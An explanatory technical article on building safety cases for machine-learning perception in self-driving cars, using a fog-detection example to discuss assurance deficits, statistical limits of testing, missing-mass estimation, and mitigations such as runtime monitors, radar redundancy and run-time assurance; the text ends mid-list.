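# Using runtime monitors and redundant sensors where more training data cannot close a gap in a safety case

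## What a safety case claims and what an assurance deficit is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, medical devices, oil platforms and military equipment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to calls for operators to argue explicitly that their installations were safe. A safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 and found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. He called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

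Machine learning makes a safety case harder to complete. Engineers can check ordinary software against a written specification, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so its developers know how it behaves mostly in the conditions their examples and tests cover. Gaps in this knowledge remain where conditions are rare or hard to record, and sometimes more data cannot close them. Developers may then add a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when the model may be unreliable, or a redundant channel, which is a second path from sensor to output that can do the same safety task. With either in place, they may argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

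One example is a car that follows traffic and brakes by itself. A forward camera feeds a machine-learning detector, which draws a box around each vehicle ahead, and the car brakes based on these boxes. The developers have tested the detector on 40,000 images from clear weather but have only twenty images of dense fog.

### Claim, argument, evidence and context

The safety case for this car contains claims, arguments, evidence and context. A claim is a statement about the system that may be true or false. An argument shows how smaller claims support a larger one. Evidence, such as a test report, directly supports the smallest claims. Context defines the terms in the claims and specifies where the claims apply. Many engineers diagram the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows. Part of the car's safety case might look like this:

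| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk of hitting a vehicle ahead is acceptably low. |
| Context | Motorways, day and night, up to 110 km/h, in clear weather, rain and fog; the list of hazards; the description of the car. |
| Argument | The risk is acceptable if the car controls each listed hazard. One hazard is that the detector misses a vehicle and the car does not brake. |
| Smaller claims | The detector finds vehicles ahead reliably enough in clear weather, in rain and in dense fog. |
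| Evidence | Clear weather: results on 40,000 images. Dense fog: results on twenty. |

The places, weather, light and speeds in the context row make up the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Road-vehicle standards call it the operational design domain. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) insist in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety claim is meaningful only relative to the surrounding system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards present. If the developers exclude fog from the operating domain, the safety case no longer includes the claim about fog, but the car can still encounter fog on the road and needs some means of detecting it.

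Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, make the larger one probable but do not prove it. Someone who accepts all the evidence can still doubt the conclusion, so engineers need a way to record how much doubt remains and where in the argument it arises.

### Assurance deficits and the confidence argument

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in a claim. Every safety case has such gaps, so the task is to find and manage them until overall confidence is acceptable.

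To make that manageable, they split the safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument covers only hazards and their controls, and each item in it must play a direct part in the chain of causes leading to the hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The car's brakes belong in the safety argument. The training of the people who labelled the fog images belongs in the confidence argument, because a missing training certificate does not cause a collision, but bad labels would make the test results misleading.

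They objected that writers of single, undivided arguments included anything that might bear on safety, "just in case". The documents grew long and rambling, necessary steps went missing, and reviewers overlooked weak points. Splitting the argument lets a reviewer first read what the car does about fog and then examine the reasons to believe it.

Hawkins and colleagues tie each piece of the confidence argument to an assurance claim point, a mark on the diagram at a place where the authors of the safety case assert something that needs justifying. Deficits can attach at three sorts of place:

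- An inference. The car's developers assert that reliable detection in each kind of weather is enough to control the hazard. Perhaps it is not, if the brakes respond too late.
- A piece of context. They assert that the list of weather conditions is complete and that "dense fog" has a clear meaning.
- A piece of evidence. They assert that results on twenty images support the claim about fog.

Evidence in a safety case must be trustworthy, meaning free from flaws in how people produced it, and appropriate to the claim. These two properties need separate justification, and trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. The twenty fog images may be sharp, correctly labelled and properly archived, but still far too few to support the claim.

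A deficit that remains after the planned work is residual, and developers must explain in the confidence argument why it is tolerable. Under the 2011 pattern, they must show at least one of two things: that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, so filling the gap would probably confirm the claim, or that the rest of the safety argument would be little affected if the claim were false. The paper illustrates both with a hypothetical insulin pump whose design document might have been corrupted by a commercial word processor. The paper treats the deficit as acceptable because users have reported no such faults in the word processor, and because testing and analysis of the finished pump would expose an error in the document.

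The case for the car is weaker. Fog reduces contrast in a camera image, so the car's developers should expect a thorough test in fog to reveal missed vehicles. They cannot honestly argue that counter-evidence is unlikely, and must instead show that the car's safety is not very sensitive to the detector's failure. A car with one camera and no other protection is as sensitive to that failure as it could be. To reduce that sensitivity, they have to change the car or the way people use it.

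Hawkins and colleagues list four ways of mitigating a deficit. Two change the system or its use. Developers can alter the design, for instance by adding a hardware backup where they cannot demonstrate that software has the properties it needs, or they can limit the conditions of use. The other two strengthen the safety case. Developers can add another, independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or they can add evidence to the confidence argument, such as wider test coverage. No team can collect evidence indefinitely, so the effort should match the risk that the deficit carries. Experts have to estimate that risk from how likely the claim is to be false and how much the main argument would be damaged if it were. This is the least certain part of the method, since the experts are judging something about which, by definition, they lack knowledge.

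### A known risk is a different problem

Suppose that tests on thousands of varied fog scenes show the detector missing the vehicle ahead in 5% of them. That is a bad result, but the developers now know how often the detector fails in fog. If a car comes up behind another vehicle in dense fog forty times a year, its detector will miss two of those vehicles a year on average. The developers can compare this rate with the limit they have agreed, find it too high and work to reduce it.

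The position is quite different with twenty images, even if the detector got all twenty right. A detector whose true miss rate is *p* gets twenty independent images right with probability (1 − *p*)^20, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. A detector that misses one vehicle in eight could therefore still get a perfect score. The calculation also assumes that the images are a fair sample of the fog the car will meet. If someone took them all on one morning on one stretch of road, the score supports no bound on the miss rate in fog elsewhere.

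Hawkins uses a distinction from the theory of argument that fits the two situations. A rebuttal is evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, the 5% result rebuts a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1%. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the support justifies the conclusion. With only twenty fog images, the developers have not justified their claim, though the small number is not evidence that the detector performs badly.

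A known risk and an assurance deficit need different responses. A known risk has to be reduced, through a better detector, another sensor or slower driving. More measurement does not reduce it, since a miss rate of 5% with a narrower margin of error is still 5%. For an assurance deficit, measurement may be enough, because the detector may turn out to be good enough. Where measurement is impractical, the developers must make the car's safety depend less on how well the detector performs. Adding a second sensor also requires a different argument in each case. A team that knows the miss rate is 5% can calculate how far the sensor would lower it. A team without a figure has to assume a pessimistic one, perhaps that the detector misses everything in dense fog, and show that the car is acceptably safe even then. As a result, the team may add protection that the car did not need.

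Test records often contain both a known risk and an assurance deficit. Two thousand images of light fog may establish a miss rate for light fog but provide almost no evidence about dense fog. If a safety case reports one figure for "fog", readers can't tell that the evidence for dense fog is missing.

Hawkins asks people writing a safety argument to look for such challenges at every level of it as they write, because people trying to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. He allows five responses: rebutting the challenge, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an argument about how people operate the system, or monitoring for counter-evidence in service. This monitoring can be as simple as recording component failures, and it warns the developers that their argument may be wrong. The runtime monitor the car needs must also protect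 the people inside when it detects a problem.

### Where the gaps arise in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a machine-learning component's safety case alongside the component itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) first set out the method, and Paterson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they go into use. Its six stages are scoping, which assigns safety requirements to the component; requirements, which turns those into measurable targets for the model; data management; model learning; verification on data that the developers have not seen; and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and the team may return to an earlier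 stage because of what it finds in a later one.

Gaps in a safety case can arise as early as the requirements. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a stop-sign detector that must find any sign on the car's path in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres. They turn this and two companion requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The detector must reach that score at each of four levels of fog, from none to high. Someone has to justify the 0.90 and define how thick "high" fog is.

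A fog bank that hides the vehicle from the car in one frame will probably hide it in the next nine too. If misses were instead independent and occurred in 5% of frames, the probability of ten in a row would be about one in ten trillion. Developers can therefore infer little about a whole encounter from a per-frame requirement until they know how misses cluster.

The shortage of fog images comes to light at the data stage. Under AMLAS, developers check whether data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, where complete means that they cover the variations named in the requirements. In an example from the 2021 guidance, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues concede there that most practical systems cannot achieve completeness, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they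 do not matter. Teams can fill some gaps with synthetic images, but this creates a new deficit about whether the synthetic fog resembles real fog.

The same question arises in verification. Paterson and colleagues describe adding simulated fog to images step by step until the detector falls below its required score. In their illustrative plot, this happens once the fog passes level 0.5. The developers may argue that the detector is robust if 0.5 is more fog than the car will meet in normal operation. But 0.5 is a setting in a fog model, while visibility on the road is measured in metres. Unless the team can convert the setting into metres, the test result supports only a vague claim about how much real fog the detector can handle.

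The deployed model runs on the car's own hardware, often in a compressed form that stores numbers less precisely, so the team has to repeat tests to show that the earlier evidence still holds. It also has to record its assumptions about the inputs the model will meet and plan how to recognise use outside the model's safe scope. For this stage, Paterson and colleagues include monitoring during operation, with a switch to an alternative component or operating mode when the model no longer meets its requirements. They list as an open question how to develop monitoring that keeps the requirements and test evidence valid throughout a system's life. AMLAS shows a team where to put the argument about a monitor but does not supply the monitor or evidence that one works.

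### What a monitor and a second channel each add

While the car drives, a runtime monitor checks whether the detector's output, or the situation as a whole, can be relied on, and raises an alarm that triggers a response if not. It does not locate the vehicle ahead, so its value depends on the fallback, which is what the car does after an alarm: slow down, stop, switch to another channel or hand over to the driver. Handing over has a weakness, because people who have come to trust a machine may be slow to doubt it.

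A redundant channel gives the system a second source of information. When the camera shows only grey, radar, which measures distance by radio echo, could still detect something forty metres ahead, and the car could go on following traffic. The decision to add radar affects the first stage of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues note in the 2021 guidance that redundancy from components that do not use machine learning may reduce the assurance burden on the component that does, and that the safety requirements for that component should reflect this. The two channels may disagree, so a design may also need a monitor to determine which one to rely on.

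Adding a monitor or radar replaces the claim that the developers could not support, "the detector finds vehicles in dense fog". With a monitor, the new claim is "the car recognises dense fog and slows down in time". With radar, it is "the radar finds vehicles in dense fog". Both new claims also need evidence from fog, though the monitor's may need less, since recognising that an image is foggy is easier than finding every grey lorry in it.

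## Deciding whether more training data could close the gap

Before the car's developers add a monitor or a radar, they should find out whether more fog images would be enough. If they say dense fog is too rare to collect, they may have evidence for that, or nobody may have estimated the cost of trying. Many teams have no agreed way to tell which is true. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on critical machine-learning applications, mostly for cars and telecommunications. Six of them described missing requirements on how varied or complete the data should be. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" A team needs to know how much data would be enough before it can show that it can't collect that much.

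### Five causes and a test for each

A gap can persist for five reasons, and several may apply to the same gap.

| Cause | Test | More data can help if |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is rare. | Count encounters by place and season. Train on growing amounts of data from that condition and plot the miss rate, which gives a learning curve. | The curve reaches the target at an amount the team can collect. |
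| The sensor does not capture the needed information. | Ask experts to do the task from the same sensor data. | The experts succeed. |
| The kind of situation is unknown. | Count the kinds that appear only once in the record. | Such kinds are few and become fewer as the record grows. |
| The world changes after training. | Train on older recordings and test on newer ones. | Retraining keeps pace with the change. |
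| Data could teach the model but not prove the claim. | Calculate how many independent encounters the proof requires. | The team can collect that many. |

The developers should run the sensor test first. It takes little effort, and if the information is not in the image, they do not need to plot a learning curve.

### What the camera captures and what the model learns

To test the camera, the developers place a vehicle at measured distances in real fog or in a fog chamber and record it with the car's own camera. Experienced people then mark every vehicle they can find in the recordings. The developers know where the vehicle stood even if nobody can see it in the images. With ordinary labelling, people mark fog images by eye, so a vehicle that neither they nor the detector can see is not counted as a miss, and the measured miss rate is too low.

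If the experts find the vehicle and the detector does not, the information is in the image, and more training may teach the detector to use it. If the experts miss the vehicle too, the information may still be there, because software can use differences in brightness that are too small for the eye to see.

A car at 110 km/h needs about 93 metres to stop for a stationary lorry if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. At a visibility of 50 metres, a dark lorry 93 metres away keeps e^(−3 × 93/50) of its contrast, or about 0.4%. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 levels of brightness, so the lorry differs from the fog by about one level. The raw output of many camera chips has 4,096 levels, so the difference there is about fifteen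 levels. Random noise of 1% would still hide the lorry in any single pixel. If software averages over the 1,600 pixels that the lorry might cover, the noise falls fortyfold to 0.025%, which is low enough for the lorry's 0.4% contrast to stand out.

A detector that learns from raw sensor data might therefore find a lorry that a person at a screen cannot. At a visibility of 30 metres, however, the remaining contrast is about 0.009%, well below even the averaged noise, and no quantity of training images will restore it. Real fog is also patchy, so the practical limit comes sooner than these figures suggest. The developers should attribute the gap to the camera only after both experts looking at the images and a small model trained on raw recordings for this one task have failed to find the lorry. This check matters most for a design that relies on cameras alone, as Tesla's does.

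If the information is there, a learning curve shows how much data the detector needs to learn to use it. Suppose the detector misses 20% of vehicles in dense fog after training on 1,000 fog images, 10% after 4,000 and 5% after 16,000. Each fourfold increase halves the miss rate. If that continues, reaching a miss rate of 1% takes 400,000 images and reaching 0.1% takes 40 million. A determined team could collect or generate 400,000 images, but probably not 40 million. With only twenty images, the car's developers cannot draw this curve, so they need a pilot collection first. A curve for lighter fog, which is easier to record, would give an early indication.

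If a curve flattens above the target although experts succeed on the same images, the labels, the model or the training method is probably at fault. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, allows for this possibility by distinguishing three sources of uncertainty: the input space and the task, the data, and the model. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the recent example of a school district that, according to a March 2026 *Wired* report, tried without success to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses. School buses are common, easy to film and familiar to everyone. Koopman speculates that the difficulty lies in end-to-end learning, where one model goes from sensor data to driving behaviour and engineers struggle to work out which examples would correct a fault.

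A gap that data has closed can also reopen. Manufacturers introduce new lorry shapes and rear lights, and the carmaker may switch to a different camera. The Fraunhofer paper lists assumptions that expire in this way among the sources of uncertainty. To measure the effect, the developers train a model on recordings up to a certain date and test it on recordings from each later quarter. If the miss rate climbs from 2% to 4% within a year, they know roughly how often they must retrain. New data closes the gap each time, but only after cars on the road have met the change, so the cars need other protection in the meantime.

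### How many encounters a proof takes

Proving that a detector works can take far more data than teaching it. Suppose the developers set a limit of one miss per 1,000 encounters with a vehicle in dense fog and want to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it. As with the twenty fog images, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developers need *n* to be so large that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

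*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

They therefore need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If test cars meet a vehicle in dense fog once in 50,000 km, averaged over all roads and seasons, they would have to drive 150 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need more than four years. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,740 encounters. Even a detector that misses only one vehicle in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in the first 3,000 encounters.

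In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to deaths on American roads. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show how safe driverless cars are in terms of deaths. They thought a few million miles without failure could support a claim about injuries or crashes, which are more common.

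Aviation reached this problem earlier because it commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could avoid the wait by repairing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend reached the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

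Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of a program, *t* hours without a failure give even odds of another *t* hours without one. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean encounters in fog give the car's detector an even chance of getting through 3,000 more. They also showed why repairs bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures appear and get repaired first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and contributes less to the failure rate. In data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

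Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft, because they do not rely on test hours alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how confidence gained before testing reduces the testing needed. If analysis of the design makes engineers 95% sure that a program contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure can support a claim about roughly 10*n* further hours. They doubt that this reasoning applies to machine learning, because engineers cannot explain why a trained network should be right in the way they can for conventional software. The doubt is well founded for the car, since nobody believes that a vehicle detector is free of faults and the open question is how often it fails.

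*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, raises the related objection to Kalra and Paddock that developers know more about a car than how far it has driven without an accident. Its author and colleagues reworked the problem to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove and that the answer depended heavily on the earlier confidence. Developers who want to reduce the 3,000 encounters in this way must therefore justify that confidence with another kind of evidence.

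Changing the model may restart the count. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is to run the repaired program for a long time. The problem is worse for machine learning because retraining can change a detector's response to images that have nothing to do with the repair. However, the car's developers can test a new version of the detector on recorded encounters in hours. Butler and Finelli found that such accelerated testing can save an enormous amount of time for systems that rarely receive inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to their one-in-a-billion requirement takes over a million years for software with ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for software with one input a day.

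Replay supports the claim only if the developers have not used the recordings in development. Once they train on the vehicles that the detector missed, or choose between versions by their scores on the 3,000 encounters, a score of zero misses no longer supports the bound, and they need new encounters.

The developers can, however, look for fog. A car that works in a foggy valley might come up behind a vehicle in dense fog forty times a year, so 75 such cars would gather 3,000 encounters. But one valley is a poor sample of the fog elsewhere, so the cars should work in several regions. The encounters also have to be independent. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a December power cut in San Francisco that stalled hundreds of Waymo cars, all of which had met the same event. Similarly, fifty cars in one fog bank supply far fewer than fifty independent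 encounters.

### Situations of a kind nobody has recorded

The developers can count, stage and search for dense fog because they can name it. They can't do any of these for a situation that nobody has thought of, but they can still estimate how often such situations will arise. This means estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet in the data. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) notes that counting past frequencies doesn't help, because every unseen kind has a past frequency of zero.

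The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, avoids this difficulty by using the kinds of scene that have appeared exactly once. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) defines it as the number of such kinds divided by the number of observations. The estimate works because a scene whose kind appears only once in the record would have been new to someone who had seen all the other scenes. The share of such scenes is a good guess at the chance that the next scene will be of a new kind.

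The same result follows from the probabilities. A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* scenes with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Summing over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is almost exactly the expected missing mass, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the developers sort a million scenes into kinds and find 500 kinds that occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 500 / 1,000,000, or 0.0005, so about one scene in 2,000 will be of a new kind. The detector may handle many of these correctly, but without evidence that it does, the developers can assume it fails in all of them. New kinds alone would then account for half the failures allowed by a limit of one per 1,000 scenes.

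The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the developers record only "fog" or "no fog", no scene will ever count as new, but if they record the exact position of every vehicle, every scene will count as new. They need categories fine enough that the detector behaves similarly within each. A road scene can contain several features at once, such as fog, a bridge and a pale lorry. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) covers this case with the same formula, but the result is the expected number of new features in the next scene.

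The estimate is not reliable for every distribution. When the probabilities of rare kinds fall off quickly, as in a geometric distribution, the relative error may stay large however much data the team collects. The 2015 paper proves that no method can succeed for all distributions. The estimate does work under a heavy tail, where many kinds are each very rare. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that its relative error then shrinks roughly as *n*^(−α/2), where *n* is the number of samples and α, the tail index, is between 0 and 1 and larger for heavier tails. That is close to the best any method can achieve. For a million scenes and an index of 0.5, the error is on the order of 3%.

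When the tail is heavy, a team can estimate the missing mass well, but more data reduces it only slowly. With an index α of 0.5, the *j*-th most common kind has a probability of about *c*/*j*², for some constant *c*. After *n* scenes, the team has probably met the kinds whose probability is above 1/*n*, which are those up to about *j* = √(*cn*). The rarer kinds have a total probability of about *c*/*j*, or √(*c*/*n*). The missing mass therefore falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so a hundredfold increase cuts it only tenfold. The developers with a missing mass of 0.0005 after a million scenes would need 100 million to reach 0.00005. In general, the missing mass falls as *n*^(α − 1), so a hundredfold increase in data cuts it about fortyfold at an index of 0.2 but only two and a half times at 0.8. The team can estimate the index from its record, because under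 this model the share of observed kinds that appear only once approaches α. If the million scenes contain 1,000 kinds and 500 of them appear once, the index is about 0.5.

Philip Koopman, a veteran self-driving safety engineer, made a similar argument about repairs. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat a process of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After the same testing, its engineers have seen only 1% of them,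 and even if they fix those perfectly, the car still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The Good-Turing estimate differs between these two cars. The car with 100 kinds of surprise has almost no kinds that appeared only once in the billion miles. The car with 100,000 kinds has about 990, which gives an estimate of one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, the same as the true rate. The assumption of a heavy tail needs checking, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A team can check it by counting the kinds of surprise that appeared only once.

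In his recent essay, Koopman adds that ordinary things can combine into a new kind of situation. Any training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a vehicle should respond differently to a person resting a hand on a stop sign's pole than to a road worker holding a pole with a stop sign on it. The number of kinds of situation therefore grows much faster than the number of objects. Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that unexpected and rare events remain a barrier to the wide use of driverless vehicles.

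### Cheaper sources of data

Developers can use four sources of evidence besides the rare events that test cars encounter, and these can change the result of the tests above.

Targeted collection is the simplest approach. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) accept that no test set can cover every real situation and propose choosing test data likely to reveal defects. One of their measures checks whether the data cover combinations of a few labels at a time. In the road-sign example from the AMLAS guidance, there are 16,856 full combinations of sign, time, weather and obstruction but only 1,107 pairs of values, and each image covers six pairs. When Sahu and Carlan enlarged the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector in this way, measured performance fell, as intended. Their method helps with rare conditions that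 somebody has listed. They recommend runtime monitors for the situations that remain uncovered.

Synthetic data can multiply rare examples. Software can use the contrast law to add fog to the 40,000 clear images, provided that the distance to each object is known. The developers then have 40,000 fog images with correct labels, even for vehicles that no person could see. The Fraunhofer paper accepts that synthetic and augmented data reduce labelling errors but warns that a poor match with real conditions can hide causes of failure during development. The developers can test for this by training one detector with the synthetic images and one without, then comparing the two on real fog images. If the synthetic images halve the miss rate, they are useful for training even if they look artificial.

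Three million simulated encounters can determine the miss rate in simulated fog very precisely, but they do not show how far it differs from the rate in real fog. To claim one miss per 1,000, the developers need real encounters to show that the difference is smaller than one in 1,000. A few hundred staged encounters, each also run in simulation, would reveal a large difference but not one of a few in 1,000. Simulation also helps with combinations, since a program can put any listed vehicle in any listed weather behind any listed bend, but it cannot supply a kind of object that nobody has put into it.

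Large fleets address the proof problem. If cars meet one vehicle in dense fog per 50,000 km, a million customers' cars each driving 15,000 km a year would meet 300,000 a year, a hundred times the number required. The detector could run in the background without controlling the brakes, so its misses would do no harm. Finding those misses is harder because a car cannot report a lorry it fails to detect. The developers need another sign that the lorry was there, such as hard braking by the driver or radar on part of the fleet. At an index of 0.5, a fleet a hundred times larger cuts the missing mass only tenfold, and the whole fleet meets ten times as many new situations each day. Koopman expects this problem as fleets expand, because more cars in more cities encounter more rare events.

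Raw sensor data can extend the limit of what the camera detects, as in the example of the lorry at 50 metres' visibility. Using it may also require a new model and new recordings, because the carmaker's archive may contain only compressed images.

### When "more data cannot close it" is justified

The claim that more training data cannot close the gap is best justified when the sensor does not capture the necessary information. If experts and a dedicated model both fail on staged recordings, more images from the same camera will not help, and the developers need another sensor or a lower speed. The claim is also justified for unknown kinds of situations if the number of kinds seen only once indicates a heavy tail. The team can keep collecting data, but it should calculate what the next hundredfold increase would achieve and plan for the situations that would remain uncovered.

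When a gap comes from changes in the world, more training data can close it only until the next change. The safety case should therefore state how long the evidence remains valid and what protects the car afterwards.

Rarity alone usually doesn't justify relying on a monitor instead of collecting more data. Fog, for example, recurs in known places and seasons, and developers can stage it or add it to existing images. If the learning curve is still falling fast enough that they can afford the data they need, they should collect it. A flat curve doesn't justify relying on a monitor either if experts can do the task from the same images. The developers should then fix the labels, the model or the training. One practitioner who spoke to Heyn and colleagues objected to safety cases that rest on the monitor alone, and wanted both the model and the monitor to contribute to safety. The same objection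 applies to a monitor added only to avoid a season of recording fog.

The difficulty of proving the detector's reliability justifies the claim that more training data cannot close the gap only for a stated miss rate. At one miss per 1,000, the car's developers may decide that 3,000 fresh encounters are too many to collect for every new version of the detector. If a monitor or radar provides enough protection to let the detector miss one vehicle in 20, then 59 encounters without a miss are enough for 95% confidence, but the same calculation then applies to the monitor or radar.

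## Choosing a mitigation and writing its requirements

Once the car's developers have good reason to think more data will not close the fog gap, they have four choices. They can narrow the operating domain so that the car does not drive itself in fog, add a monitor with a fallback, add a redundant channel such as radar, or not deploy the system. Which of these works depends mainly on why the gap exists.

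| Cause of the gap | Narrow the operating domain | Add a monitor | Add a redundant channel | Do not deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition is rare. | Works if the operator can predict or avoid the condition. | Works if the condition is easier to recognise than to handle. | Works if the second channel has evidence from that condition. | If no other choice lets the system react in time. |
| The sensor does not capture the needed information. | Works at a speed or in a place where less information is enough. | Works if the system can measure how poor the sensing is. | Works best, because it supplies the information. | If no affordable sensor captures it and the system cannot stop. |
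| The kind of situation is unknown. | Reduces the number of surprises but cannot exclude a kind that nobody has named. | Catches only situations that look or behave unusually. | Helps if the channel does not need to recognise the kind. | If new kinds alone could exceed the agreed risk. |
| The world changes after training. | Limits use until the developers have retrained the model. | Helps if the change shows in the inputs. | Helps if the change affects only one channel. | If the world changes faster than the developers can retrain. |
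| Data could teach the model but not prove the claim. | Reduces exposure, so a weaker claim is enough. | Moves much of the proof to the monitor. | Lets each channel meet a weaker target if they rarely fail together. | If the remaining claim is still beyond proof. |

Narrowing the operating domain can be the cheapest mitigation. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, describes a camera drone that might fail and fall to the ground once in a thousand hours. The drone is not safe by certification standards, but flying it only over unpopulated land may be safe. A geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone may not cross, can enforce that limit because the drone can measure its own position. A geofence cannot keep a vehicle out of fog, because fog has no fixed boundary. A shuttle bus on a short route can stay in the depot on foggy mornings,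 but a car on a motorway may drive into fog an hour after setting off in sunshine, so it still needs a monitor and a fallback.

A monitor suits conditions that are easier to recognise than to handle. In safety-argument templates from the consultancy Adelard, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) ask whether engineers can identify a region of operation that is safe and useful, and describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the model. They also ask whether the system can detect that it is leaving the region and act on it. For the car, the region might be every combination of speed and visibility in which it can stop within the distance it can see. Engineers cannot define such a region for situations of an unknown kind, so a monitor protects less well against them.

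A redundant channel lets the car keep driving, and it is the only option that replaces information missing from the camera image. Radar might also detect a lorry whose shape was absent from the camera detector's training data, because a radar echo does not depend on a learned category. But the carmaker has to pay for the sensor in every car, and the developers have to decide what happens when the channels disagree.

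The developers should not deploy the system if the other choices leave the risk above the agreed limit. Without automatic following, a person would drive, so the developers should compare the car's performance in fog with a human driver's. They can also combine choices. For example, the car might have radar to detect vehicles further ahead, a fog monitor to reduce its speed and a rule against automatic driving when visibility falls below 30 metres.

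### A stop sign in fog

Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector also struggles in fog but needs a different mitigation. Radar, which can find a stopped car in fog, cannot read a sign. A map that lists every stop sign could serve as the second channel, since fog does not affect it. The developers could also limit automatic driving in fog to motorways, which have no stop signs, though this would not help the detector of vehicles ahead.

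A map fails for different reasons than the detector does. Road workers put up temporary signs, councils remove old ones, and satellite positioning can be several metres out, whereas Paterson and colleagues require the detector to place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. If a sign is on the map but no longer on the road, the car may stop for no reason. Paterson and colleagues treat false stops as a hazard too, because a vehicle behind may hit the car, and they require the chance of a false detection to be below 1% in each frame. At 30 frames a second, a detector at that limit would still report a false sign about every three seconds, so the car should not brake based on a single frame.

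### A complex function with a simple checker

The oldest architecture for this problem pairs a capable component that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the "simplex architecture" that Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998, and to Sha's later phrase "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards organisation ASTM adopted the idea for drones in 2017. In its current form, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) calls the method run-time assurance. Applied to the car, it works in five steps:

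1. An input manager checks the sensor data for validity and consistency, and passes on only data that the other safety components can trust.
2. The complex function, here the camera detector and the software that follows traffic, produces a command such as "hold 110 km/h".
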